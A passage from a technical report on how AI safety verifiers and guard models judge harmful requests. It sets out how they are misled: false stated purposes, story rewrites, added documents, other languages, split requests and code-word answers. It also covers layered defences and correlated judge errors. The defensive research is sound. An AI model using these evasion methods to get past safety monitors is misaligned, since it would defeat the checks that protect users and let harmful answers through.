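If helping a laptop thief does 20 units of harm, the limit is 4.8%. The service should answer the question when it is asked without context, at 2%, and refuse the user who mentioned someone else's bag, at 86%. For a nerve agent, where the harm might be a million units, the limit is about one in a million, and no explanation in a chat could bring the probability that low. For the charger, the harm is close to zero, so the service can answer everyone. Evidence of intent therefore matters most for requests of moderate severity.

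A safer answer can reduce the need for that evidence. If the assistant leaves out ways around disk encryption, helping a thief might do only 2 units of harm. The limit would then rise to 33%, assuming the answer is still as useful to an honest user. This is a strong argument for safe-completions on the laptop question, but it does not justify ignoring intent when the evidence of malice is as strong as the remark about the bag.

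A user's earlier conduct is a clearer reason not to judge each answer alone. An office building's closing time is harmless information, but it becomes dangerous to give after the user has made a threat. OpenAI's tests of safety summaries support using this history, at least for violence and self-harm. OpenAI presents the summaries as an addition to safe-completions, so its system judges the answer in light of what the user has revealed.

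Authorisation matters because a limited answer may be useless to a professional. A hospital's security team may need details of an attack that would be dangerous to give to an anonymous user. OpenAI's access programmes address this by vetting some users in advance. The refusals that Campbell and colleagues found show the harm of treating defenders like possible attackers, but not how much verified authorisation would reduce it. A direct test would give a verifier the same requests with and without a confirmed credential, and include both honest professionals and malicious users with stolen accounts.

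## How the verifier can be misled, and how it is protected

The user whose request is being judged writes most of what the verifier reads. The user chooses the wording, the language, the stated reason and any document pasted into the chat, and indirectly shapes the assistant's draft answer. The service controls only the policy and any records it adds. Markers in the input separate the policy from the user's text, but the verifier follows them only because it learned to in training, and it can fail to do so.

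A verifier can go wrong in four ways:

- *Following instructions in the text.* The verifier treats a sentence in the request as an order from the service. This can happen innocently, for example when a user asks for a summary of a staff manual that tells moderators which messages to approve.
- *Accepting a false purpose.* The verifier applies the right policy but relies on an untrue explanation, such as a laptop thief's claim to be a repair technician.
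- *Reacting to style or irrelevant context.* The verdict changes with the tone of a text or with an unrelated document beside it, although the potential harm is the same.
- *Missing the meaning.* The verifier does not understand the language, the slang or a private code, as happened when the Ash user wrote about self-harm in symbols.

The same weaknesses can cause false positives. In the cyber defence competition, for example, honest claims of authorisation made refusals more likely.

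### Style and irrelevant features

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured how style affected four open safety judges from 2024. They took 100 answers that human annotators had labelled, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. Annotators who labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels gave the same labels at least 99% of the time. The story format had the largest effect on the judges.

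| Judge | Harmful answers missed (of 50), original | As stories | False alarms (of 50), original | As stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge (Llama 2 13B) | 6 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

With the story format, three of the four judges missed more harmful answers and raised fewer false alarms, so the format seems to have pushed their verdicts towards "safe" rather than making them erratic. Llama Guard 3 moved slightly in the other direction. The news style doubled the harmful answers that HarmBench's judge missed, from 6 to 12, but hardly affected the other judges. The bulleted lists made little difference. The samples are small, and WildGuard's increase amounts to five answers.

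A judge can be swayed by features of an answer that don't affect its safety, such as an opening apology. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 general models for this, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Each model was asked which of two copies of an answer was safer, and the copies differed only in an irrelevant feature, so the correct response was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo had a net preference of 97% for the apologetic copy, where 100% would mean choosing it every time, and GPT-4o had one of 83%. Command R had a net preference of 49% for the copy without the apology, and Command R Plus almost always recognised the tie. Training data may explain some of these preferences. Assistants often apologise when they refuse, so safe answers in the data tend to contain apologies, and a judge can agree with human labels partly by learning to look for them.

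The effects were smaller in a more realistic test, where the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding an apology to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the two answers changed it by up to 29. Order can also bias a verifier that compares two arguments, though not one that reads a single request. This is why Islam and colleagues shuffled the hypotheses when they trained ARBITER.

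Larger models usually agreed with human raters more often, but they were not consistently more robust to irrelevant features. A service that chooses the verifier that best matches human labels could therefore pick one that is easily swayed. Some judges also gave inconsistent verdicts on repeated runs. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran it again on the same pairs, even with its randomness setting at zero.

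### Harmless documents around the request

Many assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search system adds relevant documents to the user's question before the assistant answers. If the service sends the verifier both the question and the documents, the request may be one sentence among several pages. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects five models: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and the two sizes of gpt-oss, which were prompted to act as guards. Each guard judged 6,795 harmful requests, first on their own and then with five Wikipedia passages. The passages were harmless and should not have changed any verdict.

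On average, the guards changed their verdict on 10.9% of the requests, and 72% of these changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing its verdict on 24% of the requests, and about nine in ten of those changes were for the worse. The guards also judged about 54,000 answers from eight assistants, and changed their verdict on 8.4% of them when the documents were present. Of 150 of these changes checked by hand, 64% were for the worse.

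A single document was enough to cause most of the changes, and adding more made little difference. For most of the guards, random documents affected judgments of answers somewhat less than relevant ones did, but the results for requests varied by guard. Length and relevance therefore explain only part of the problem.

The guards also changed their verdict on about 14% of 1,569 harmless requests, but two thirds of these changes were corrections. Encyclopaedia text seems to make a guard more likely to answer "safe" whatever the request, which removes some false positives but adds false negatives. A service that tested its verifier only on harmless requests might conclude that the documents helped.

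Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found less of a problem in 13 judges, including newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they paired each request with a short explanation that belonged to a different request, the judges' F1 scores barely changed. Newer models may well be more robust, but the two experiments differ in other ways. A short explanation is less distracting than five passages of at least 1,000 characters each, and an F1 score can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions.

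### Unfamiliar languages and new words

Most guard models are trained mainly on English. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models could tell if an assistant had complied with a policy, using conversations in ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Zulu. Doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries wrote the initial questions. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules, and two other models wrote one conversation in which an assistant followed the policy and one in which it broke a rule. Google Translate translated the policies and conversations, and Abdullahi and colleagues discarded translations that scored below a quality threshold. The table gives F1 scores for some of the models.

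| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7% | 30.3% | 41.8% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 98.5% | 87.6% | 76.5% |
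| DeepSeek-3.1 (671B) | 98.4% | 83.1% | 80.6% |

Nearly all the models, including both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, did worse outside English. The exception was PolyGuard, a multilingual guard whose English score was already low. Translating the policy as well as the conversation lowered the scores of 11 of the 15 models, so a service that receives a request in Yoruba will usually get better results by keeping its policy in English. Some of the loss may come from machine translation. The test also measures whether an assistant's reply follows a policy, which is only part of judging a user's request.

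English is not always the safest language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied assistants' own refusals, not separate guards. They collected 1.9 million responses to harmful prompts in ten languages from 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. The failure rate was highest in English for 22 configurations: all 16 Grok ones, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones.

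Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model from educational testing to separate the possible causes. It gives the probability that assistant *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L* as

*P*(safe) = σ(*α*ᵢ[(*θ*ⱼ + *δ*ⱼ_L) − (*β*ᵢ + *γ*_L + *τ*ᵢ_L)]),

where σ converts any number into a probability. The first pair of terms describes the assistant: *θ* is its general safety and *δ* is its adjustment for the language. The next three describe the difficulty of the prompt in English (*β*), of the language as a whole (*γ*) and of this prompt in this language (*τ*). The factor *α* measures how sharply a prompt separates safer assistants from less safe ones.

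The value of *τ* tended to be high for prompts about physical harms, such as theft and weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, although a few severe mistranslations produced extreme values. Native speakers also found that some prompts with high values were well translated but depended on local culture. A service that translates every request into English before the verifier reads it may therefore miss some of the meaning.

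In the same experiment, a newer model, GPT-5.2, graded the responses, with encouraging results. Two of the researchers independently graded 300 of them across the ten languages and agreed with its safe-or-unsafe verdict 93% to 97% of the time. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but the researchers relied on Google Translate for the other foreign languages, so they may have missed some of the same nuances as the model.

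New words cause similar problems within a single language. Alloula and colleagues collected 194 English prompts that used slang or referred to events from after July 2024, close to when the judges' training data ended. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%. It brought smaller judges such as Llama 70B close to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but slightly lowered Qwen3's score. For prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explaining regional terms did not consistently help, probably because most judges already knew them.

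A service could therefore keep a glossary of new slang and include the relevant entry when it escalates a request to the verifier, instead of retraining it. The definitions should come from the service's own staff or records, since a user could supply a false one. A glossary would not have helped with the Ash user's private code.

### Marking the request as data

A service can mark the request as material to classify, to keep the verifier from following instructions in it. The service puts the policy in a separate message, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, encloses the user's text in clear boundaries, and tells the verifier that nothing inside them can change its task. Marking does not protect against a user who lies about their purpose, because the verifier can treat a thief's story as data and still believe it. It also does not help the verifier understand an unfamiliar language.

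She and colleagues tested a related measure against irrelevant context, telling the guards to ignore any retrieved documents in the input. The guards then changed fewer verdicts on answers, and three of the five changed fewer on requests. But for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes on requests was for the worse. More reasoning helped only slightly. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b changed about 0.5 percentage points fewer of its verdicts on requests and 1.5 points fewer on answers.

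The documents in this experiment contained no instructions, so the results do not show how well marking stops a verifier from following embedded instructions. They do show that telling a model to ignore part of its input does not reliably remove that part's influence. A service that can separate the documents from the request could also run the verifier on the request alone and look more closely when the two verdicts differ. This would require an extra call, and the request alone would sometimes lack context that the verifier needs.

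### Restricting the output format

A service can limit the verifier to a fixed set of verdicts, such as 0 and 1, and reject any other output. Then, even if the verifier follows an instruction planted in the request, it cannot pass new instructions to the assistant or reveal its policy to the user. The verifier can still return the wrong verdict, which is enough to release a harmful answer. Limiting the output also does not address the other three failures.

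The service also needs a rule for when the verifier gives no valid verdict. In the experiment with added documents, gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort ran out of tokens before giving a verdict in about 20% of cases. If the service treated a missing verdict as "harmless", any request that prevented a verdict would go through. Refusing, trying again with less reasoning or asking a person would be safer, though each has downsides for honest users.

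The choice of labels can affect how closely a verifier follows its policy. Alloula and colleagues gave their judges altered policies, one of which allowed any mention of self-harm and forbade any mention of sexual content. To apply the new rules, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5%. Their accuracy on the original policy was about the same whether or not the prompt included it. The judges were apparently relying on rules they had learned in training.

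When Alloula and colleagues asked the judges to sort the same prompts into classes 1 and 2, without mentioning safety, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often in response to the altered rules. A service with unusual rules might therefore get better results from neutral labels, because the verifier would follow those rules more closely. But Alloula and colleagues warn that a more adaptable judge is also more vulnerable to incorrect or irrelevant information. Someone would have to test whether such a judge also follows instructions in the request more readily.

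### Training on misleading examples

In *adversarial training*, developers collect texts that misled the verifier, label them correctly, and add them to its training data. This can reduce any of the four failures if the training data include examples of it. But the verifier may learn to handle those particular examples without becoming more robust in general.

Eiras and colleagues found that deliberate manipulation could make some judges pass every harmful answer. The most resistant was HarmBench's judge, which its developers had already tested for some kinds of robustness. But that judge also had the largest increase in harmful answers it missed when the text was rewritten as a story, so its resistance to manipulation did not protect it against a change of style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports systematic failures when the data, the assistant or the attack differs from those used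 to validate a judge. Developers therefore need to test a verifier on kinds of text left out of its training.

Developers can train the verifier on some languages and rely on it to generalise to the rest. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity and trains a guard on 13 widely used ones drawn from the groups. This avoids having to label examples in every language, but it assumes that harmful meaning carries over between languages in the same group. The smallest version of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), with 0.8 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 86.1% on a multilingual benchmark it had not been trained on. That benchmark consists of translated English prompts, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model handles slang or harms that have no English equivalent.

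### Judging the request together with the answer

A false purpose can make a request look innocent, but it does not change what the assistant's answer would enable someone to do. The verifier in *Verifying Intent and Harm* (Thota, Lei and colleagues, 2026) therefore reads both the request and a draft answer before the service releases the answer. The paper compares versions that read only the request, only the answer, or both, all using Gemini 3 Flash and the same procedure. The table gives the F1 score for each version.

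| Type of harm | Request only | Answer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.1% |
| Prompt injection | 84.6% | 81.1% | 93.4% |
| Phishing | 95.6% | 94.4% | 98.1% |
| Malicious code and cyber abuse | 82.1% | 88.9% | 92.7% |
| Harmful or dangerous content | 90.1% | 92.6% | 95.8% |

Reading both the request and the draft answer worked best for every type of harm. For cyber abuse, the answer was more informative than the request, probably because a request for code can sound routine while the code shows what it does. For phishing, the request alone was almost enough. A service that must respond quickly might therefore wait for a draft only on some subjects.

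The draft answer can also reveal the meaning of something the verifier missed in the request, such as a slang term. But it may add little if it is in the same unfamiliar language as the request. The user also influences the draft, for example by asking for a story, and the judges that Eiras and colleagues tested missed more harmful content when it was written as a story.

### Splitting the judgement among several checks

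Thota and colleagues also divide the verifier's work among three roles, each a separate prompt to the same model:

1. The *Task Analyst* looks for signs of malicious intent in the request, and the *Safety Analyst* looks for practical harm in the answer. Both read the full exchange, but neither sees the other's report.
2. Each analyst reads the other's report and can revise its own.
3. The *Judge* reads both rounds and decides whether to release the answer. Its instructions give severe practical harm more weight than an innocent-looking purpose. If the purpose is clearly legitimate and the Safety Analyst objected only to sensitive vocabulary, the Judge should allow the answer.

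Suppose a thief claims to repair laptops and the assistant drafts an explanation of how to get around disk encryption. The Task Analyst might accept the claim, but the Safety Analyst should still object to the explanation, and the Judge should then block it. If the draft explained only ordinary account recovery, the Judge would probably let it through.

The system averaged an F1 of 95.2% across 18 test datasets, compared with 89.8% for the strongest existing method on each dataset. A single prompt that asked Gemini 3 Flash to reason about both intent and harm averaged 87.2%. On harmless requests that contain alarming words or subjects, the system had a false positive rate of 6.2%, compared with 11.6% for the single prompt.

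Thota and colleagues then tested the system against attackers who know its general structure but cannot see its instructions or internal reports. They used GPT-5 mini to rewrite harmful requests from the test data to disguise their purpose, which produced 8,413 new requests. The table compares designs by F1 and false positive rate on ordinary tests, and by the share of disguised attacks they let through.

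| Design | F1 | False positive rate | Disguised attacks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt with reasoning | 86.1% | 11.6% | 21.9% |
| Task Analyst only | 81.1% | 10.8% | 28.6% |
| Safety Analyst only | 85.8% | 17.2% | 16.4% |
| Block if either analyst objects | 86.8% | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| Block only if both object | 80.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Majority vote | 88.2% | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| One round of reports | 90.1% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
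| Two rounds and a Judge | 92.7% | 6.2% | 7.3% |

The Task Analyst was the easiest to mislead when used alone, as expected when an attack disguises its purpose. The Safety Analyst resisted better but objected to too many harmless exchanges. Blocking whenever either analyst objected stopped most attacks but also refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Only the full system did well at both stopping attacks and accepting harmless requests. In another test, where attacks targeted the Judge's final decision, the full system let through 8.9% of them, compared with 24.1% for the single prompt.

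Disguising the requests raised the full system's failure rate from 4.1% to 7.3% and the single prompt's from 12.8% to 21.9%. The full system still failed less often, but both rates rose by about three quarters, so it does not seem especially resistant to disguise.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The full system has an F1 of about 95% in the results by dataset but 92.7% in the comparison of designs. Its recall in that comparison is 91.8%, so it missed 8.2% of harmful exchanges, twice the 4.1% reported elsewhere. The tables may average over different data. A rule that blocks only when both analysts object should let through at least as many attacks as either analyst alone, but it let through a smaller share than the Task Analyst did. The analysts must therefore have given different verdicts in different runs, so small gaps between designs are weak evidence that one is better.

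In the invented example, the first stage escalated 950 harmful and 49,950 harmless requests. With a recall of 91.8% and a false positive rate of 6.2%, the full system would block about 870 harmful requests and about 3,100 harmless ones, for a precision of 22%. The single prompt, with a recall of 84.1%, would block about 5,800 harmless requests and have a precision of 12%. Both estimates assume the escalated requests are about as difficult as the test data.

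The full system took 2.81 seconds per exchange, compared with 1.43 for the single prompt, so Thota and colleagues recommend it as a second stage for uncertain or high-risk cases. The system does not need the strongest model. With Llama 3 8B in all three roles, it averaged an F1 of 91.8% across the 18 sets, higher than Gemini 3 Flash with a single prompt.

Separate roles help most when a user lies about their purpose, because the Safety Analyst can object to an answer even if the Task Analyst believes the user. They help less with an unfamiliar language, because all three roles are prompts to one model, so they share its gaps in knowledge and can make the same mistakes. A service can use different models instead. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B in a jury that decided by majority vote, partly because one of the models tended to prefer the first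 answer in a comparison and another the second. Irrelevant features affected the jury much less than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the answers still influenced its decisions.

### Withholding the details of a verdict

A refusal that names the rule and quotes the words that triggered it helps both honest and malicious users rephrase the request. A service can keep these details in its logs and show the user only a general refusal, which makes it harder to learn from failed attempts how to mislead the verifier. However, the verifier remains just as likely to fail on a particular request, and honest users have less information to use when challenging a mistake.

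Thota and colleagues assume that attackers cannot see the analysts' reports, but they did not test how much this secrecy helps. They also did not revise the disguised requests after refusals, as a persistent attacker might, since even a general refusal shows that an attempt has failed. If each attempt had an independent 7.3% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a verifier that recognises one disguise will probably recognise similar ones, but a verifier that rarely fails on a single request can still fail against a much larger share of attackers. The service can reduce that risk by limiting repeated attempts and reviewing the accounts that make them, as OpenAI does for biological, chemical and cyber misuse.

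## Combining the verifier's score with the first classifier's score

An escalated request has two scores, one from the first-stage classifier and one from the verifier, and the service has to turn them into one decision. Suppose the classifier gives the laptop question 0.4, the verifier gives it 0.1, and the service refuses everything above 0.2. The service would answer the question if it used only the verifier's score, but refuse it if it averaged the two scores, which gives 0.25.

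McKenzie and colleagues averaged the two scores in their cascade. Pona and colleagues replaced the probe's score with the verifier's, and pointed out that averaging halves both the benefit of a good verdict and the damage from a bad one. Neither method accounts for how reliable each classifier is or how rare harm is. A third method accounts for both by treating the scores as separate pieces of evidence and combining them with Bayes' rule.

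### Combining the scores as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an escalated request is harmful after the verifier has returned its verdict:

*P*(harmful | verdict, escalated) = *P*(verdict | harmful, escalated) × *P*(harmful | escalated) / *P*(verdict | escalated).

The equation for a harmless request has the same denominator. Dividing one equation by the other therefore removes it and leaves the same odds rule that applied to evidence of intent:

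odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × *P*(verdict | harmful, escalated) / *P*(verdict | harmless, escalated).

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly a verdict indicates harm. In the example of a million requests, a verdict of "harmful" has a likelihood ratio of 45 (90% divided by 2%). Multiplying the odds of 950 to 49,950 by 45 gives odds of 42,750 to 49,950, which is the same 46.1% probability as before.

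A verdict of "harmless" has a likelihood ratio of 10% to 98%, or about 0.1, and lowers the probability that the request is harmful from 1.9% to 0.19%. That is still nearly twice the base rate of 0.1%, because the first classifier scored the request high enough to be suspicious.

So far the calculation has used only the fact that the first stage escalated the request. The score itself holds more information. In the earlier comparison of threshold and band rules, 300 of the escalated harmful requests and 500 of the harmless ones scored above 0.9. If the verifier's error rates are the same at every score, the probabilities are:

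| First-stage score | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Probability of harm if the verifier condemns | Probability of harm if the verifier clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 300 | 500 | 96.4% | 5.8% |
| 0.9 or below | 650 | 49,450 | 37.2% | 0.13% |
| All escalated | 950 | 49,950 | 46.1% | 0.19% |

The verifier's verdict of "harmful" is almost certainly right for a request that the first classifier scored above 0.9, but more often wrong than right for the other requests. A service that replaces the first score with the verdict loses this distinction.

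Replacement has another problem when the verifier returns a probability. Developers often tune a verifier on data in which about half the examples are harmful. On such data, a request this verifier labels harmful has a 97.8% probability of being harmful, and one it labels harmless has a 9.3% probability. These figures are far too high for real traffic. The next table shows the result of each rule if the verifier returned these probabilities and the first stage's probability was accurate. The last column uses a base rate of 0.017%, the figure for hateful threats at OpenAI.

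| Rule | Verifier condemns, base rate 0.1% | Verifier clears, base rate 0.1% | Verifier condemns, base rate 0.017% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 97.8% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Average | 49.8% | 5.6% | 49.1% |
| Combine as evidence | 46.1% | 0.19% | 12.7% |

The average in the first column is nearly right only by coincidence. When harm becomes rarer, the correct probability falls to 12.7%, but the average hardly changes. To correct a verifier's probability, the service can convert it to odds, divide by the odds of harm in the data used to tune the verifier, and multiply by the odds of harm among escalated requests.

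The calculation is often easier with logarithms. The *logit* of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so multiplying odds becomes addition. In the example, the base rate contributes −6.91, escalation adds 2.94 and the verdict adds 3.81. The total is −0.16, which converts to a probability of 46.1%.

Adding the full contribution of each score is correct only if the two scores are independent among harmful requests and among harmless ones. Suppose harmful and harmless requests are equally common, and two equally good classifiers each give a request a logit of 2, or an 88% probability of harm. If the classifiers are independent, the logits add up to 4, or 98%. If the second duplicates the first, the probability stays at 88%. In a simple model where both scores follow bell curves with the same spread, each logit should have a weight of 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between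 the scores within each class. With *r* = 0.5, the combined probability is about 93%. Averaging the logits is therefore right for two identical classifiers but too cautious for two independent ones.

A service with enough labelled requests can estimate the weights by logistic regression instead of assuming a value for *r*. The labelled requests should be escalated ones, since the rule will apply only to those.

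### When both stages raise the same false alarm

The likelihood ratio of 45 depends on the verifier labeling only 2% of the escalated harmless requests as harmful. The real rate will be higher if the features that misled the first classifier also mislead the verifier.

If the verifier labels 10% of these harmless requests as harmful, the likelihood ratio falls from 45 to 9. The odds that a request is harmful after a "harmful" verdict are then 950 × 9 to 49,950, a probability of 14.6%. The service would wrongly refuse 4,995 requests instead of 999, while the verifier catches the same number of harmful ones.

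It takes surprisingly little correlation to do this. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the probability that two safeguards both fail on the same input:

*P*(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their separate failure rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. The same formula works for false alarms. The first stage flags 5% of all harmless requests, and the verifier would condemn 2% of them if it read everything. The table assumes that it still catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives.

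| Correlation between false alarms | Escalated harmless requests condemned | Wrongful refusals | Probability that a condemned request is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 999 | 46.1% |
| 0.13 | 10% | 4,995 | 14.6% |
| 0.40 | 26% | about 13,200 | 6.1% |

Shared misses lower a cascade's recall less than independent misses do. The service refuses a request only if both stages flag it, so a miss at either stage lets a harmful request through. Suppose that, of all harmful requests, the first stage misses 5% and the verifier would miss 10%. If the misses are independent, the cascade's recall is 85.5%. If the verifier's misses include all of the first stage's, recall is 90%. Shared misses are instead the main danger when each safeguard can refuse a request alone, because a harmful request then gets through only if every safeguard misses it.

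### How often language models make the same mistakes

Two early studies showed that language models share many errors even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models and more answer choices, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even after the analysis accounted for company.

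A verdict of harmful or harmless has only one wrong answer, so two verifiers that are both wrong always agree. What matters there is how often both are wrong at once. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that allows for the agreement expected by chance. When there are only two labels and no probabilities, it reduces to

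*k* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two independent classifiers that are each 90% accurate will agree on 82% of cases, since both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, they have 0.09 more agreement than expected out of a possible 0.18, so *k* is 0.5. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy, compared each model with those in its group from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

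In another experiment, nine models judged whether 39 models had answered questions correctly. Each judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after adjusting for the judged models' accuracy. A verifier that reads a draft answer might be similarly lenient towards an assistant like itself, though the experiment tested factual correctness, not harm.

Newer studies report the correlation between judges' errors directly, and some convert it into a number of effective votes. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*, this number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items,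 compared with fewer than one expected for independent judges of the same accuracy. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Better ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar pattern among 21 judges used to check e-commerce labels. Errors were more correlated within a model family than across families, but switching families removed only about a third of the correlation.

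More accurate judges can have more correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. The three were right about 92% of the time on average, but made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors were slightly more correlated on a safety dataset, where they were right only 71% of the time.

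Pairs of one frontier model and one small open model shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. This is partly because their accuracy differs. When one judge is wrong 11% of the time and the other 34%, their correlation cannot exceed about 0.49, even if the stronger judge errs only where the weaker one does. But 0.07 is well below that limit, which is encouraging for cascades that pair a small first-stage model with a large verifier. An independent opinion from a weak model can still add little accuracy, however. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 but raised the accuracy of a majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier judges from different companies did better alone, at 93.3%.

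### Whether a different kind of classifier helps

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports a comparison closer to a verifier's work. The test used 1,119 labelled actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which should be blocked. Three Claude models and one model recorded as GPT-5.5 each judged every action. A separate layer of 174 rules checked each action's text for patterns without using a language model.

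Two of the language models each missed 10.5% of the actions that should have been blocked. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of these actions, but the overlap was 5.2%. The rule layer missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% were missed by both the rule layer and one of the models, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

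*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two language models, ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of what an independent one would. For the rule layer and the judge, *g* is 0.119 and the result is about 2.

The next table lists the correlations from these experiments. Yang's figures are medians over pairs, with an action sent to a human reviewer counted as a miss.

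| Classifiers compared | Task | Error correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | Sentence inference | 0.39 | Kohli |
| Judges from the same family | E-commerce labels | 0.53 | *SynthAVE* |
| Judges from different families | E-commerce labels | 0.34 | *SynthAVE* |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | Choosing the better answer | 0.21 | Hossain and colleagues |
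| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | Hossain and colleagues |
| The same three models | Safety comparisons | 0.60 | Hossain and colleagues |
| A frontier model and a small open model | Choosing the better answer | 0.07 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Two language models | Blocking agents' actions | 0.43 | Yang |
| A rule layer and a language model | Blocking agents' actions | 0.01 | Yang |

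The rule layer is only partly independent of the judges. Its developers had tuned or patched it using cases from two of the three test collections. On the third, it missed 52.9% of the actions that should have been blocked, and the overlap between its errors and the judges' errors was about halfway between what independence would produce and complete overlap. The experiment also didn't include anyone trying to get past the safeguards.

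Yang also found that a classifier's accuracy alone does not predict how much it adds to a combined system. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but any three of the language models together would already have blocked every additional action those rules caught. A service choosing a verifier therefore needs to test it on the requests its first classifier gets wrong.

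Alotaibi and Ahmed are less optimistic about mixing methods. They ran attacks against seven safeguards around an older open model, including a guard model, two activation probes and a filter for unusual text. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model succeeded on many of the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above or below that. They adapted the attacks to each safeguard separately, so the correlations show whether two safeguards were vulnerable on the same harmful subjects, not whether they failed on the same text.

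Their test of the complete system is more directly useful to a service. Combining the separately measured error rates gave an expected false refusal rate of 60%, but the complete system refused 83% of the harmless requests. The estimate for successful attacks was also too low.

Some requests are harder than others, so two classifiers can make the same errors even if they work in completely different ways. The studies differ on how much difficulty explains, from 7% of Kohli's gap in accuracy to between 32% and 62% of the correlation between Yang's language models, depending on how Yang measured it. The Bayes calculation needs only the error rates on escalated requests, whatever the cause of the shared errors. But the cause matters to a service trying to reduce the correlation, because a verifier from another company may make errors on the same hard requests.

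### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ is the best-documented deployed design that combines both scores. It aims to stop *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get detailed answers to most harmful questions on a subject, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A written "constitution" of allowed and forbidden content guides the creation of the training data.

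The previous generation used one classifier for the user's request and another for the assistant's answer. Attackers got past them by spreading a harmful request over several harmless-looking parts, or by having the assistant answer in code words that made sense only when read with the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request while the assistant is still writing. Testers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often, but the new classifier needed 50% more computation.

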